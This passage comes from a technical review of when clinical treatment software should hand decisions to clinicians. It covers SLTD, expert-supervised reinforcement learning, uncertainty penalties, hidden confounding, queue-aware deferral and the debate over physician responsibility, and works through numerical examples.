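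$$V_{\text{target},t}(s)=\sum_a \pi_{\text{tar}}(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\text{mix},t+1}(s')\Big]$$

Here π_tar(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the target policy chooses treatment *a*, and *r* is the immediate reward. V_mix is the value of the next state when clinicians decide in the states already marked for deferral and the software decides in the rest. Replacing π_tar with the clinician policy gives V_defer.

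Take the earlier fluid example as one sampled model. Suppose the software would give the woman with septic shock the large volume at eight, and clinicians would give the smaller one. Weighting the noon values by their probabilities gave 68% survival after the large volume and 77.5% after the smaller one, so V_target is 68 and V_defer is 77.5. Deferral therefore gains 9.5 percentage points of survival, and this model adds one to the count in favour of deferral unless *c* is larger than that. The other 199 models have different probabilities and produce different gains.

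The system computes all of this before the patient arrives. For a sepsis model with 750 states and 20 time steps, the result is a table of 15,000 yes-or-no entries, and at the bedside the system only has to look one up. A drawback is that the table stays fixed during treatment. If a patient responds unusually badly to vasopressors at eight, her state at noon will reflect it, but the probabilities that the system attaches to the 200 models won't change.

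The purpose of the repeated passes is less clear. Joshi and colleagues say the passes refine the deferral probabilities, but in the printed pseudocode each pass overwrites the shares from the previous one. Averaging the passes would reduce the sampling error. With 200 models and a true share of 40%, the error in a single pass is about 3.5 percentage points, enough to change the decision in states close to the threshold.

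### The cost, the threshold and early deferral

The cost *c* has the same units as the reward. If survival earns 100 points, then *c* = 0.5 means that a deferral has to add at least half a percentage point to the chance of survival, or one extra survivor per 200 deferrals. Joshi and colleagues want clinical experts to set *c*, and suggest a smaller cost in critical care than in chronic illness.

SLTD's constant deferral cost, *c*, is a simplification, since it is the same for the first deferral of a shift as for the thirtieth. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead makes the expert's accumulated workload part of the state, so that each deferral affects how accurate the expert will be later. SLTD's equations, as written, also subtract *c* only for the deferral under consideration, so they don't count the clinician time saved when a deferral in the morning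 prevents three more in the afternoon.

The system defers when more than a fraction τ of the models sampled from the posterior predict that deferring will bring a gain larger than its cost. At τ = 0, one model in 200 is enough, and at τ = 1 the system never defers. When Joshi and colleagues tuned both settings for the highest value in their four test problems, the best τ was 0.2 in two and 0.4 in the other two. So the best version of SLTD sometimes deferred even though most of the sampled models predicted that the software would do better or that the gain from deferring would be too small to cover the cost.

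With a single sampled model, the share is either 0 or 1, so every threshold τ below 1 gives the same decision.

SLTD can defer before any harm is visible because the gain includes all the later effects of the present choice. In the fluid example, it can hand over at eight, before the excess fluid does any damage. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar situation for language models that carry out tasks. Waiting may reveal whether help is needed, but an irreversible action can remove options a helper would have used, so deferral is most useful just before such an action.

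Joshi and colleagues state as a corollary that SLTD defers at the earliest step where the probability exceeds τ. This follows from the definition, since the rule applies at every step. It doesn't guarantee that the system will defer early enough for a real patient, which also requires the dynamics models to predict the later harm.

### Counting models and ignoring the size of the harm

Suppose a system draws only ten models, and the gains from deferring under them are −3, −2, −1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Let *c* be 0.5 and τ be 0.4, the values that tuning selected for one of Joshi and colleagues' two HIV problems. The gain exceeds *c* in six of the ten models. That share, 0.6, is greater than τ, so the system defers.

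The mean gain, however, is only 0.02, because the three models in which the clinician does worse have larger differences than the six in which the clinician does better. After subtracting the 0.5 penalty for deferring, deferral loses 0.48 on average.

Now suppose that deferring gains 20 in one model and loses 0.1 in each of the other nine. The mean gain is 1.91, well above the cost, but deferring is better in only 10% of the models, so the system does not defer. If the units are percentage points of survival, this decision avoids a likely loss of 0.1 points but carries a one-in-ten chance of losing the patient 20 points.

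The rule counts models and doesn't account for how much better or worse the clinician would do in each. In the first example, the loss of 3 could be a loss of 300 without changing the decision. This is equivalent to deferring when a percentile of the gain, set by τ, is above *c*. At τ = 0.4, it is the 60th percentile.

An expected-value rule would defer when the mean gain exceeds *c*, and would reverse both decisions. A tail-risk rule would use only the worst cases for each option. One version subtracts *c* from every gain, averages each option's harm over the two models in which it does most harm, and chooses the option with the lower average. In the first example, the average harm is 0.75 for keeping the decision and 3.0 for deferring, so the system would keep it. In the second, the averages are 9.45 and 0.6, so it would defer.

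The expected-value and tail-risk rules can lead to different decisions. If deferring gains 3 in two of ten models and loses 1 in the other eight, the mean gain is −0.2, so an expected-value rule leaves the decision with the software. The tail-risk rule defers to the clinician, because the loss is 2.5 in each of the software's two worst models and 1.5 in each of the clinician's.

| Gains from deferring in ten models | Models above *c* | Mean gain | SLTD | Expected value | Tail risk |
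|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, −1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 6 | 0.02 | Defer | Keep | Keep |
| 20 once, −0.1 nine times | 1 | 1.91 | Keep | Defer | Defer |
| 3 twice, −1 eight times | 2 | −0.2 | Keep | Keep | Defer |

Counting has some advantages. A single implausible model can't decide the outcome unless τ is very low, whereas a gain of 20 in one model of ten dominates the mean. Rare models are also hard to sample. A model with a posterior probability of 1% has a 13% chance of not appearing among 200 draws, and a tail-risk rule's decision could depend on whether it appears.

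Lowering τ to 0.05 would make SLTD defer in the second example, but it would also make SLTD defer if one model showed a gain of 0.6 and nine showed losses of 3. Developers could instead keep the original rule, add a second one with a high cost and a low threshold, such as *c* = 10 and τ = 0.05, and have the system defer if either condition holds. The second rule would trigger deferral only for large harms, including improbable ones.

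Joshi and colleagues compared SLTD with a method that maximises expected value. That method treats deferral as one more action the software can take, but deferring hands over the rest of the treatment permanently, and the method has no information about what clinicians would do. Because the two methods also differ in these ways, the comparison cannot show whether counting models works better than averaging their gains.

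### Thresholds on uncertainty

A simpler system could defer whenever the outcome is uncertain enough, without comparing itself with clinicians. If it measures uncertainty by total variance, it will often defer on the wrong patients. For example, suppose one patient has a 50% chance of survival whoever decides, and another has a 90% chance under the software and 97% under the clinician. If survival is scored as 1 and death as 0, the variance under the software is 0.25 for the first patient and 0.09 for the second. The system would hand over the first patient, for whom the clinician can do no better, before the second, whose chance of survival would rise by seven percentage points.

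Using model uncertainty alone removes the outcome randomness, but a threshold on the spread of the target policy's value could still trigger a deferral that makes the patient slightly worse off under every model. Suppose three models estimate survival at 72%, 64% and 75% under the target policy, and at 70%, 62% and 73% under clinicians. The estimates for each policy vary by 11 points because the models differ on how ill the patient is, but the target policy is two points better in all three. SLTD subtracts one value from the other within each model, so the variation cancels and SLTD doesn't defer.

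One remedy is to measure uncertainty about the difference in expected outcomes between two treatments. *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (Jesson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) applies the law of total variance to a treatment's effect, the difference between a patient's expected outcomes with and without it. The system withholds a recommendation when model uncertainty about that effect exceeds a threshold.

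The usual alternative was to discard patients by their *propensity score*, the probability that someone with their recorded features received the treatment. A score near 0 or 1 means that nearly all similar patients were treated alike. But a large group can still include plenty of treated patients when the probability of treatment is low. Jesson and colleagues showed this with an artificial problem built from images of handwritten digits. Half of the images were nines, and only one in nine of these received the "treatment". That still gave twice as many treated nines as treated examples of most other digits. A conventional propensity cut-off would start to reject the nines, for which the evidence was best, while model uncertainty identified the twos, which had all been treated.

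Jesson and colleagues also removed all unmarried mothers from the training data of an infant-health benchmark and then tested on everyone. The outcomes were simulated, so the true treatment effects were known. With half of the recommendations withheld, one model's error in estimating these effects was 1.3 when using model uncertainty to choose which to withhold, and 2.3 when using the propensity score, which was no better than withholding at random. The experiment did not penalize withheld recommendations, so it measures how well the system identifies cases where its estimates are unreliable, but not whether a clinician would do better in those cases.

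A treatment can be worth recommending despite a large variance if the direction of its effect is clear. A treatment that adds 20 points of survival, give or take 5, is beneficial even though the size of the benefit is uncertain. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) therefore withholds the recommendation only if the interval around the effect includes zero. It also widens the interval to allow for a chosen amount of hidden confounding. When the researchers hid one variable from the model in the infant-health benchmark, deferring on either source of uncertainty reduced the error rate. *B-Learner* (2023) repeated the experiment with the same deferral rule but a different way of estimating the interval.

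### A deferral rule for patients with heart failure

Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, combined the propensity score and the effect interval in one rule. Their system defers if either of these holds:

- The propensity score is outside set limits, so too few similar patients received one of the treatments.
- The interval around the treatment effect includes zero, after allowing for statistical uncertainty and hidden confounding.

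One practical reason given for the first condition is that clinicians who almost always treat a certain kind of patient the same way probably don't want advice.

Gutman and colleagues applied the framework to patients hospitalized with acute heart failure who then developed kidney injury. Doctors must decide whether to reduce these patients' dose of diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, or to maintain or increase it. Reducing the dose may protect the kidneys but harm the heart, and no clear guideline exists. The researchers used about 200 features from 2,157 hospital stays and held out 530 of the stays for testing. The framework deferred 69 of these under the first condition, leaving 461.

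The second condition deferred another 139 of the 461 remaining stays, bringing the total to 208 of 530, or 39%. Gutman and colleagues give the number remaining as 481, which does not match the other figures. For this step they used a single best estimate of the effect, with no margin for statistical error, and allowed for only a small amount of hidden confounding. Their setting, exp(0.1), conventionally means that the true odds of treatment may differ from the estimated odds by a factor of up to 1.11. So for roughly three in ten of the remaining patients, an unrecorded factor with a modest influence on doctors' choices could reverse the recommendation. The posterior in SLTD does not allow for hidden confounding, so a rule based on it would miss these cases.

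Gutman and colleagues' main estimates of benefit apply only the first condition. The outcome was how far creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, returned to its level at admission. They estimated an average return of 45.8% and 40.9% under their two best policies, compared with 22.1% under the doctors' actual choices. But the estimate for reducing everyone's dose was 37.6%, and they could not rule out that this works as well as the personalised policies. Reducing everyone's dose did worse than current care on readmission for heart failure, as did the policy with the 45.8% return.

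The framework covers one decision between two treatments at a fixed time. Gutman and colleagues consider it difficult to extend to a course of treatment, because each added decision leaves fewer patients with comparable histories. They also acknowledge that deferring based on uncertainty may not give the best combined results for the software and the clinician. The effect interval compares the two treatments but does not estimate how often clinicians choose the right one when the interval includes zero.

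*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) presents a method for learning from records when to defer to a clinician. The method assumes that the true propensity scores may lie anywhere within a set range around the estimated ones, and the policy must be robust to every value in that range. Hidden confounding therefore affects the choice of who decides as well as the choice of treatment.

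### Requiring the software to prove its case

SLTD leaves the decision with the software unless enough models favour the clinician. Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, start from the clinicians' usual treatment and depart from it only on strong evidence. For each state and step they test the hypothesis that the learned treatment is no better than the usual one. The policy uses the learned treatment only if

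$$P(Q_{\text{learned}} \le Q_{\text{clinician}} \mid \text{data}) < \alpha,$$

where *Q* is the value of giving that treatment now and following the combined policy afterwards. They tried α = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

This is nearly the same inequality as SLTD's with no deferral cost and τ equal to α, but the two methods use different settings. In the first two ten-model examples, at least one of the ten models favours the clinician, so expert-supervised learning would give the clinicians' treatment at all three levels of α. If two treatments are equally good in every model, SLTD lets the software decide, while expert-supervised learning keeps to usual practice.

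The algorithm draws *K* models from the posterior and splits them in half. It chooses the learned treatment by majority vote of the first half and tests it on the second. With 25 possible treatments, one will often look best by luck in a given set of models, and testing it on the same models would make it look better than it is.

How often the policy departs from usual practice depends on how much clinicians' decisions vary. When nearly all doctors follow one guideline, the records contain few examples of alternatives, so the posterior for those alternatives is wide and the test seldom passes. When doctors disagree, the records contain more evidence about each option, and a better one can be easier to identify. Sonabend-W and colleagues illustrate the benefit of deferring with a toy problem in which a swimmer moves through six positions against a current. In one position, the average of the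 sampled values was higher for swimming left, which was the wrong choice. The uncertainty was large enough for the test to fail, so the policy followed the recorded behaviour and swam right.

Sonabend-W and colleagues then used the method on sepsis records from 12,991 intensive-care stays, with 1,000 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The resulting policy differed little from what doctors had done, and they conclude that the data could not support anything better. Several methods without such a test produced policies with clearly lower estimated values. A test this strict protects patients from a poor policy, but a hospital that used it for deferral would leave nearly every dosing decision to its clinicians and get little from the software.

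Sonabend-W and colleagues apply the test during training and take the clinician's treatment to be the most common one in the records for that state, so the finished policy can select it without consulting anyone. SLTD uses the same kind of estimate to calculate the gain, but then hands the decision to a real clinician, who may choose a different treatment.

### Rules for a single decision

One-step learning to defer compares the software and the human directly, as the Mozannar and Sontag rule did for diagnosis. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) states the rule for any loss function. The best rule picks whichever of the two has the lower expected loss. The loss function can give a fatal overdose more weight than a delayed recovery, so the rule can account for the size of harm in a way that SLTD does not. The rule leaves out everything after the present step.

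Joshi and colleagues also built a one-step version of SLTD that defers according to the immediate reward but still uses a dynamics model and allows for later deferrals. This version may perform nearly as well as the full one when a treatment's effects appear quickly, as with insulin and blood sugar.

Under all the rules so far, the system either makes the decision or defers it to the doctor. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) describes policies that return a set of treatments the evidence can't separate. One of its two methods compares upper and lower confidence bounds on the expected outcomes, and the other uses conformal prediction. With two treatments, this is the same as deferral, since the system either recommends one or returns both and leaves the choice to the doctor. With 25 dose combinations, the system might rule out 22 and leave the doctor to choose among three. A shortlist helps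 the doctor more than full deferral does, but it may omit the best treatment for her patient.

### Avoiding uncertain treatments without a handover

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, use model uncertainty to train a cautious policy and never defer to a human. Both train the policy on trajectories simulated by an ensemble of dynamics models. Without some restraint, this training tends to find treatments that look excellent only because the models mispredict their effects.

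MOPO reduces the reward for uncertain steps:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where *u* is an estimate of the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. The two drugs from the previous section show the effect. Drug A has an estimated success rate of 0.750 with a standard deviation of 0.120, and drug B 0.748 with 0.030. If *u* is the standard deviation and λ is 1, their scores become 0.630 and 0.718, so the policy learns to prescribe drug B. MOReL stops the simulation when the models disagree too much about what happens next, and assigns a large penalty. The policy learns to stay where the models agree.

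This kind of caution works when a well-supported alternative exists. If the patient is unlike anyone in the records, every treatment carries a large penalty, and a MOPO policy still recommends whichever has the highest score. Deferring to the clinician is useful then, if the clinician knows something that isn't in the records. A hospital could combine the two approaches by taking a target policy trained with MOPO and adding SLTD to decide when to use it.

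Both methods rely on disagreement between models as a sign of error, but Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found it to be a weak sign. They trained seven networks to predict the movements of a simulated running robot and compared the predicted trajectories with the actual ones. Over the first ten steps, the average prediction error rose from about 0.03 to 0.14, while disagreement among the networks changed only modestly. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.31.

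Kim and Sreenath measured how far each recent stretch of a simulated trajectory was from the most similar stretches in the recorded data. This distance tracked the error much better, with a correlation of 0.94. Each step in a simulation can look plausible by itself even when the whole sequence resembles nothing in the records.

The finding applies to SLTD only in part. SLTD uses disagreement about which choice leads to the better total outcome, and this disagreement can grow over a long course even if the models differ little at each step. Kim and Sreenath also worked with robots, not patients, and did not test deferral. But if the simulations from a hospital's models drift away from reality in the same direction, the models will agree on the wrong gain. This is most likely for harms that appear many steps later, which are the harms that early deferral is meant to prevent. Developers could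 measure how closely each simulated course resembles real patients' records and have the system defer when the resemblance is poor, whatever share of the models favours deferral.

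## Why deferral should make treatment safer, and where the argument fails

All of these rules rest on the same argument about safety. Joshi and colleagues give a short version of it. Developers can rarely guarantee that a target policy beats clinicians in every patient state, so in the states where it does worse, handing over works as a "safety protocol". The argument has four premises:

- The software's plan is sometimes worse than the clinician's.
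- The system's uncertainty identifies those cases.
- A competent clinician is available in time.
- The clinician decides as well after a handover as she would have otherwise.

The most doubtful assumptions in the argument are that uncertainty identifies the software's bad treatment plans and that a competent clinician is free to take over. Few people would dispute that the software is sometimes worse than a clinician, and only experiments can show how clinicians behave after a handover.

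### How good the selection has to be

Suppose the software makes 1,000 treatment decisions, and in 100 of them its plan is worse than the clinician's. A detector flags 200 decisions for handover, including 80 of those 100. Each worse plan caught scores 1. Each of the 120 needless handovers loses 0.2, because the clinician does slightly worse than the software in those cases, and every handover loses another 0.1 for staff time. The net score is 80 − 24 − 20 = +36. Flagging 200 decisions at random would, on average, catch only 20 of the worse plans and hand over 180 others needlessly, for a net score of 20 − 36 − 20 = −36.

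| Who decides | Harmful plans caught | Needless handovers | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software always | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinician always | 100 | 900 | −180 |
| Clinician on a random 20% | 20 | 180 | −36 |
| Clinician on the detector's 20% | 80 | 120 | +36 |
| Clinician on exactly the harmful plans | 100 | 0 | +90 |

With these costs, deferral pays only if more than 25% of the flagged plans are harmful. The detector reaches 40%, and random flagging 10%.

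The result also depends on how often clinicians correct the harmful plans they receive and how often the software produces such plans. If clinicians corrected only 55% of them, the whole gain would disappear. The gain could also disappear if the software improved and produced fewer harmful plans. With a detector that catches 80% of harmful plans and flags about 13% of the rest, deferral breaks even when 53 plans in 1,000 are harmful, and at 30 in 1,000 the net result is −17. A software update could therefore make a helpful deferral system harmful, unless the developers adjust it.

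One simple way to select cases is to let whichever party is more confident decide. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this can be less accurate than either party alone, even when both are calibrated. Here is an invented case with 100 patients, where the software and a doctor each estimate the chance that a drug will help:

| Software's estimate | Doctor's estimate | Patients | Patients the drug helps |
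|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 72 | 72 |
| 90% | 40% | 8 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 8 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 12 | 8 |

Both parties are calibrated. Each estimates a 90% chance of benefit for 80 patients, and the drug helps 72 of them. If each predicts a benefit whenever its estimate is above 50%, each is correct for 84 patients. Following the more confident party gives the correct prediction for only 76, because a party that estimates 90% is always wrong when the other disagrees.

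The theorem covers any fixed rule that turns two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, there is some situation in which it is less accurate than the worse of the two. The exception is when a party gives a probability of 0 or 1, because a calibrated party is then always right. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes.

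Data on how clinicians and the software do with the same patients would also solve the problem. Anyone who had seen the table could predict a benefit when the two estimates agree and no benefit when they differ, and would be right about 96 patients. SLTD has part of this information, because hospital records show what clinicians chose and what happened next. SLTD has to use the dynamics model to estimate what the software would have achieved for the same patients, so it can select the right cases only if that model is accurate.

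### How small errors add up

A model that is nearly right at each step can still be far off over a whole course of treatment. Let the course have *H* steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every state and treatment, the model misplaces at most a fraction ε of the probability among the next states. For example, if the true chance of recovery is 70% and the model predicts 71%, ε is 0.01.

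*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a proof technique that shows how these errors accumulate. Start with the true dynamics and replace one transition at a time with the model's version. Replacing the transition after step *h* sends at most a fraction ε of patients to a different state. For those patients, the total can change by at most *H* − *h*, the number of rewards still to come. Adding up the changes gives

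$$|V-\hat V| \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\varepsilon\,(H-h) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

A 1% error per step over 15 steps therefore allows an error of 1.05 in a value that can be at most 15.

Researchers call this result the simulation lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the error as growing quadratically with the horizon, while *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as growing linearly. Both fit the formula, because the error grows with the square of *H* in absolute terms but in proportion to *H* as a share of the highest possible value.

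If the only reward is survival at the last step, each of the 14 transitions can add one percentage point of error, so the estimated chance of survival could be off by 14 points. That is more than the 9.5-point gain from deferring in the earlier fluid example.

This is a worst case, in which every error pushes the same way. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) showed that the usual bounds are also loose because of how they treat compounding probability errors. The simple sum counts errors as if a simulated course could depart from the true one repeatedly, but it can depart only once. Correcting for this over 15 steps lowers the bound from 10.5 to about 7.1 when the error per step is 10%, but makes little difference when it is 1%.

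In practice, the errors can be larger than a developer expects. *A Note on Loss Functions* points out that many models learn by minimising the distance between the predicted and actual next state, which is not the same as ε. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure to 80 in half of patients and lets it fall to 50 in the rest. A model that always predicts 65 has the smallest possible squared error, but no patient has that pressure, so ε is 100%.

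The survey also gives a version of the lemma in which error comes from both the model's inaccuracy on the kind of data it learned from and the difference between the policy under study and the policy that produced the data. For deferral, this means the estimated value of the clinicians' choice is usually more accurate than that of the software's choice. The estimate for the software's choice is least reliable where the software departs most from normal practice.

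### Confident and wrong

Hidden confounding is a harder problem, because it does not widen the posterior. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 20% to 10% in mild cases and from 60% to 50% in severe ones. Half of all patients are severe. Doctors give the drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. In 10,000 records, the outcomes would be:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 2,000 deaths among 4,000 | 600 deaths among 1,000 |
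| Mild cases | 100 deaths among 1,000 | 800 deaths among 4,000 |
| All cases | 2,100 deaths among 5,000 (42%) | 1,400 deaths among 5,000 (28%) |

If the records omit severity, a model can learn only from the bottom row, where the drug appears to raise deaths by 14 percentage points. The drug actually lowers deaths by 10 points in both groups. The standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, so the model's estimate has low uncertainty but the wrong sign.

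A deferral rule based on this model would fail too. The software would learn to withhold the drug from everyone, with an estimated survival of 72%, compared with 65% under clinicians in the same records. Deferring would therefore appear to lower survival by seven percentage points, with a standard error of about half a point. Practically every model drawn from the posterior would show a loss, so SLTD would never defer to clinicians. But actual survival when the drug is withheld from everyone is 60%, so deferring would have saved five more patients in every hundred.

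*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a third kind of uncertainty, alongside model uncertainty and outcome randomness. The paper calls it *delphic* uncertainty and defines it as the variation in a policy's value across all the "worlds" that would have produced the same records. The table's bottom row fits both a world where severity is hidden and the drug helps and one where there is no hidden factor and the drug kills. Patients' survival under the software is 60% in one world and 72% in the other, and more records would not narrow that gap.

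Pace and colleagues estimate delphic uncertainty by training several models, each of which infers its own version of the hidden factor from a patient's course. They reduce the value of treatments on which the models disagree, much as MOPO does for model uncertainty. They report better policies on a simulated sepsis benchmark and on health records.

Developers could apply the same idea to deferral. In the drug example, deferring gains five points in one world and loses seven in the other. A system that gave the two worlds equal weight would put the chance that deferring helps at 0.5, above the 0.4 threshold that Joshi and colleagues used in two of their tests. But developers cannot estimate those weights from the records, so they would have to choose them. Pace and colleagues also sample only some of the possible worlds, and could still miss a hidden factor unlike any in their models.

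Alternatively, the system could ask about the missing fact. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls this clarification, meaning that the system keeps the decision but seeks information that could explain what looks like randomness. The most useful question is the one whose answer would do most to settle the decision. Here the software could ask the doctor whether the patient is severely ill. But it could use the answer only if some of its training records included severity, and developers can build in a question about a missing factor only if they know it is missing.

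Some researchers treat hidden confounding as a reason to defer. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* notes that people are good at acting on factors missing from the data. In the drug example, the doctors can see who is severely ill, and their patients do better than the software's would. However, the system cannot tell that it should defer to the doctors, because it lacks the information that makes them worth consulting.

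### Knowing when to stop in a new hospital

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, avoid accumulating errors by having their software imitate an expert instead of predicting the patient's future. It learns from full records at one site and from records at a new site that show patients' states but not their treatments. The dynamics at the new site may differ in any way. The software must rarely stop at the original site, and at the new site it must do nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

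The method, called SeqRejectron, uses the fact that many policies can fit the original records equally well. It follows one of them and picks a few others as *validators*. The software defers at the first state where a validator would choose a different treatment. Suppose several policies reproduce the vasopressor doses at a hospital that saw little kidney failure. When a patient with kidney failure arrives at the new hospital, the policies may choose different doses, which would show that the original records don't determine her dose.

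This works whatever the dynamics, because the patient's course is the same as under the expert as long as the software does what the expert would have done. For policies that always give the same treatment in the same state, the number of records needed grows with the highest total loss a course of treatment can have and with the complexity of the set of policies, but not with the length of treatment itself.

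For 1,000 candidate policies, the theorem still requires more than 200,000 patient courses from the new hospital to guarantee with 95% confidence that the software's excess cost stays below 10% of the maximum. That is about ten times the number of patients used to develop medDreamer's sepsis model.

Goel and colleagues got useful results from far less data in a simplified version, which they tested on a pendulum, three Atari games and a walking robot. The software learned from 30 demonstrations and then faced changed conditions, such as a pendulum that was 40% heavier or robot motors that had lost 60% of their torque. Handing over to the expert closed 99.8% of the gap between the software and the expert on the pendulum, 61% to 98% in the games, and 51% on the robot. Under the original conditions, the software stopped in only 1.6% to 6.2% of runs.

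The failures matter more for medicine. When the robot was shoved once at the start of a run, deferral recovered none of its losses, because the later states looked familiar. In one variant of *Space Invaders*, handing over late was worse than never handing over. Validators that were copies of the robot's policy trained on resampled data, as in an ordinary ensemble, recovered 16% of the gap, compared with 51% for validators trained to disagree in the new conditions. Many medical systems measure uncertainty with ordinary ensembles.

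Goel and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the guarantee. The software may stop in nearly every case at the new site, and the expert must be able to take over at any time without penalty. The guarantee is also relative to the expert the software imitates, so it doesn't cover a target policy meant to improve on clinicians.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that when some mistakes are irreparable, any algorithm that learns during use will in general either ask a mentor for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The paper finds an exception when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this exception to long-run reward. Its algorithm asks for help in unfamiliar states and otherwise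 relies on what it learned in similar ones. Over time, its average performance approaches the mentor's, and its rate of requests falls towards zero.

Their bound on the average shortfall can take a very long time to shrink, and it shrinks more slowly when the state has more dimensions. If each of the 38 features in Sun and Tang's sepsis data counts as a dimension, halving the bound takes about 3 × 10²³ times as many decisions. The bound is a worst case, and real patients vary in fewer than 38 independent ways. The result shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it gives a hospital no usable guarantee.

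### When the clinician is busy, tired or worse

So far a competent clinician has always been free to decide. On a real ward she may have other patients waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts, who work through a queue. The system defers when the model's chance of being right is below

$$1-\frac{M(b)}{c_e},$$

where *c_e* is the cost of a wrong answer and *M*(*b*) is the full cost of one more deferral when *b* cases are already waiting. That cost includes the expert's time and the delay for everyone else in the queue.

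Suppose the system is making the last decision of a shift. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a handover a penalty of 0.1, as in the 1,000-decision example. Each waiting case adds 0.02 per round, and the expert has a 50% chance of finishing one case in each round. With an empty queue, the system defers any answer less than 88% likely to be right. With ten cases waiting, the threshold falls to 48%. An answer with a 30% chance of being wrong would therefore go to the expert if the queue were empty, but to the user if ten cases were waiting.

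The system also has to learn how reliable its confidence is, but it gets feedback on whether an answer was right only when it defers. If its initial estimate is too optimistic, it stops deferring and never gets the feedback needed to correct that estimate. The algorithm therefore starts from a pessimistic estimate, which makes it defer more often early on. In tests that included medical exam questions, accounting for the queue helped when experts could not keep up and made no difference when they could.

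Treatment is harder in two respects. Unlike an exam question, a patient in septic shock may deteriorate while waiting for review. The experts in this model are also always right, so every review reveals the correct answer, whereas a doctor's choice of dose shows only what that doctor would do.

Clinicians' skill also varies. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tires over a shift of more than ten hours and recovers for a while after lunch. Its method lets the deferral rule depend on the time or on other measures of the expert's condition. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows experts' accuracy and availability to change, and some of its experts drift between perfect accuracy and guessing. Both papers study classification tasks in which each case is separate, so a bad handover does not affect the next one.

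SLTD uses a single clinician policy, and Joshi and colleagues assume for simplicity that the clinician follows it exactly after a deferral. Suppose a patient has a 62% chance of survival under the software's treatment and a 65% chance under the average clinician's, but 72% with the day doctor and 58% with the night doctor. SLTD would defer on both shifts, which would lower the patient's chance of survival by four percentage points at night. The method can allow for uncertainty about what the clinician will do, but someone would still have to measure how doctors differ.

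Bias raises a similar difficulty. Habli and colleagues describe how clinicians can be distracted by competing pressures or show clinical inertia, which means leaving a treatment unchanged when the patient's condition has changed, though they add that inertia is not always harmful. If clinicians treat some group of patients badly and the records show it, SLTD will estimate a low value for deferring and leave those decisions with the software. This protects the patients only if the records also contain evidence for a better treatment, which is unlikely when nearly every doctor makes the same mistake.

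Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made a broader objection in *JAMA* in August 2026. They argued that once software is consistently better than doctors at a task, having a doctor correct its errors is likely to make care worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), their evidence includes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People working with software did better than people alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than software alone when the software was better. They also cite a trial in which people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The four acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of them have financial interests in AI companies.

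The 1,000-decision example supports part of this objection. If clinicians fall further behind the software, so that each needless handover loses 0.5 instead of 0.2, the detector's net gain drops from 36 to zero. But the objection applies most strongly to having doctors check everything. A deferral rule with accurate estimates would hand over less often as the software improved, and would stop when clinicians no longer had an advantage on any case. The argument about deskilling, which cites endoscopists whose own skills declined after they worked with AI, is harder to answer. Deferral would leave doctors with less routine practice and send them mostly the difficult cases.

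### Who answers for the treatment

In a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue instead that clinicians should choose treatments however accurate the software becomes. UVA Research News summarised the commentary in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Parsons and Rodman accept that software can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing a treatment also means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and that someone has to answer for that decision. In their view, a clinician owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the result.

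The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a similar position in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which makes physicians responsible for balancing competing risks in line with each patient's goals. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) replies that Emanuel and his co-authors overlook much of what physicians offer beyond diagnosis and treatment selection.

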